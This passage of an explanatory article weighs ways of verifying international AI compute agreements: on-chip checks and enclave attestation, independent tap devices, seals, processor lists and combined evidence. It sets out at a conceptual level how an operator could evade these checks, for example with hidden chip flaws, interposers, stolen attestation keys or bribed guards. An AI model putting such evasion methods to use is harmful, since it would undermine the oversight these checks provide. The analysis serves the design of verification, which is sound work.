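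Cankaya's side considers this unrealistic for processors as complex as AI accelerators. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, and a saboteur may not need to change the visible circuit. Researchers have built hidden flaws by altering only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which is very hard to see even with an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues cite work suggesting that close examination of selected areas can find some hidden analogue changes, but they also list chip scanning among the more ambitious steps. Even a clean result would apply only to the chips inspectors had taken apart.

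The record of existing products supports the sceptics. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security hardware. They also point out that manufacturers have commercial reasons to put speed ahead of security, and that leading AI chips have no region reserved exclusively for security functions. The number of vulnerabilities found partly reflects that people are looking for them, but a flaw in the hardware itself usually can't be repaired after manufacture. In Baker and colleagues' example, replacing four million accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

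They conclude that checks inside AI chips face "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges", though they allow that existing features may be good enough. So the two sides agree more than it may seem about today's chips, and disagree mainly about whether better ones are worth working towards. Cankaya holds that no state should have to trust a rival's processor, however well somebody has examined it.

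### Separate devices that check each other

Alternatively, each side can bring simple equipment it trusts, and the two sides can compare results, as with the hashes from the Secure Gateway Device. They then have to agree only on parts such as optical splitters, which contain no software and are much easier to examine than a processor.

The same principle can apply when a verification facility reruns a model. The verifier may need fast accelerators that it doesn't trust. It can give such an accelerator the prompt but withhold the answer that the prover declared, and use a small trusted device to compare the accelerator's answer with the declared one. A manipulated accelerator would then lack the answer it had to fake. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover could also convert its program to run on hardware from a supplier the verifier trusts.

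Supporters of checks inside the chip have good objections to this as well. The verifier's devices are also in the prover's building, where somebody could open or replace them. The devices need plaintext or session keys, and a hidden cable could bypass the devices entirely.

Separate devices are fewer and simpler, which weakens the objection about tampering. The boundary taps for a large site might need only about 150 programmable chips, which inspectors could guard in a few locked rooms. If a design proved flawed, the parties could replace it without replacing the accelerators. This advantage shrinks if an agreement requires a sensor at every accelerator. Baker and colleagues expect that a system with small margins of error might need millions of sensors.

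The need for plaintext is harder to avoid, because checks inside the chip work best with confidential computing on, while taps work best with it off. As a compromise, Baker and colleagues suggest turning on confidential computing only for occasional tests on a small part of the hardware. These tests would reveal less about the rest of the site, but the verifier could compare their results with those from the taps.

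### Seals, guards and several kinds of evidence

Physical protection could make enclaves more useful in an inspection. The parties could put each server in a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows visible damage if somebody opens it. Inspectors would check a random sample, and cameras would monitor the rest. This would make it harder for an operator to install an interposer unnoticed, even for a few minutes. But technicians regularly open servers to replace faulty parts, so inspectors would have to attend repairs or examine the machines afterwards.

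A sealed server doesn't prevent an operator from using a key stolen from another machine. The verifier would also need to have a list of the processors at the site and reject reports from any others. Intel says platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold, so such a list is possible. Inspectors would have to guard these processors from the factory onward, because an operator could otherwise extract their keys before installing them.

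Blockchain services that rely on enclaves have begun to use similar lists, according to Chuang and colleagues. Some also check that a machine is in a known cloud datacenter instead of a stranger's home. This check reassures users who trust the cloud company to guard its building. In an inspection, it would prove only that the machine is in the building of the party under suspicion.

Baker and colleagues also propose combining several kinds of evidence, each of which an operator would have to falsify in a different way. These include checks inside the chips, network taps, sensors for power use and other physical measurements, protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If an operator used a stolen key to certify falsely that 10,000 accelerators were idle last week, the power meters would show that they were running, and the technicians who installed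 the interposer might report it.

If three such methods each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, and their failures were independent, together they would expose it in 87.5% of cases:

```
1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.875
```

The real figure could be much lower, because the failures may have a common cause. The same guards might protect the enclosures, the taps and the meters, and an operator that bribed them could defeat all three. Supporters of separate devices add that a cheating state has to avoid detection by every method on every attempt, since a single exposure could end the agreement. This is a reasonable argument for accepting imperfect methods, provided that exposure would have serious consequences for the state. States could start using personnel-based methods soon, because they need no new hardware.

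### Who can rely on an enclave?

An enclave on a server in a well-run datacenter is still worth having for a commercial customer. It protects against other tenants, remote intruders and administrators who control only the software, as long as flaws like the one in *Fabricked* are fixed. The customer still has to trust the company's physical security and should find out where the machine is. If anyone may host the server, as on some blockchain networks, a valid attestation report on its own is no longer good evidence that an enclave exists.

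A company overseen by a domestic regulator controls its own building, and any company can afford the equipment to attack an enclave physically. But the regulator can make surprise visits, seize machines, question staff under oath and prosecute them for falsifying reports. It may also be able to demand design documents from the chipmaker. With sealed servers and a list of approved processors, attestation could therefore be useful evidence of what the declared machines were running. Regulators in countries that import their chips would have less influence over the chipmaker and might have to rely more on inspections and power records.

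A rival state has neither the regulator's legal powers nor a reason to trust the chip's maker. It could use an enclave's certificates to look for contradictions in what the operator declares, but it would need evidence from equipment it controls before accepting the certificates as true. Guards and seals would reduce the danger of interposers, but not the danger that the chip's designer had built in a way to cheat. For an agreement between rival states, Cankaya's approach has the stronger case today, though nobody has built a complete system of that kind and tested it against a determined state.
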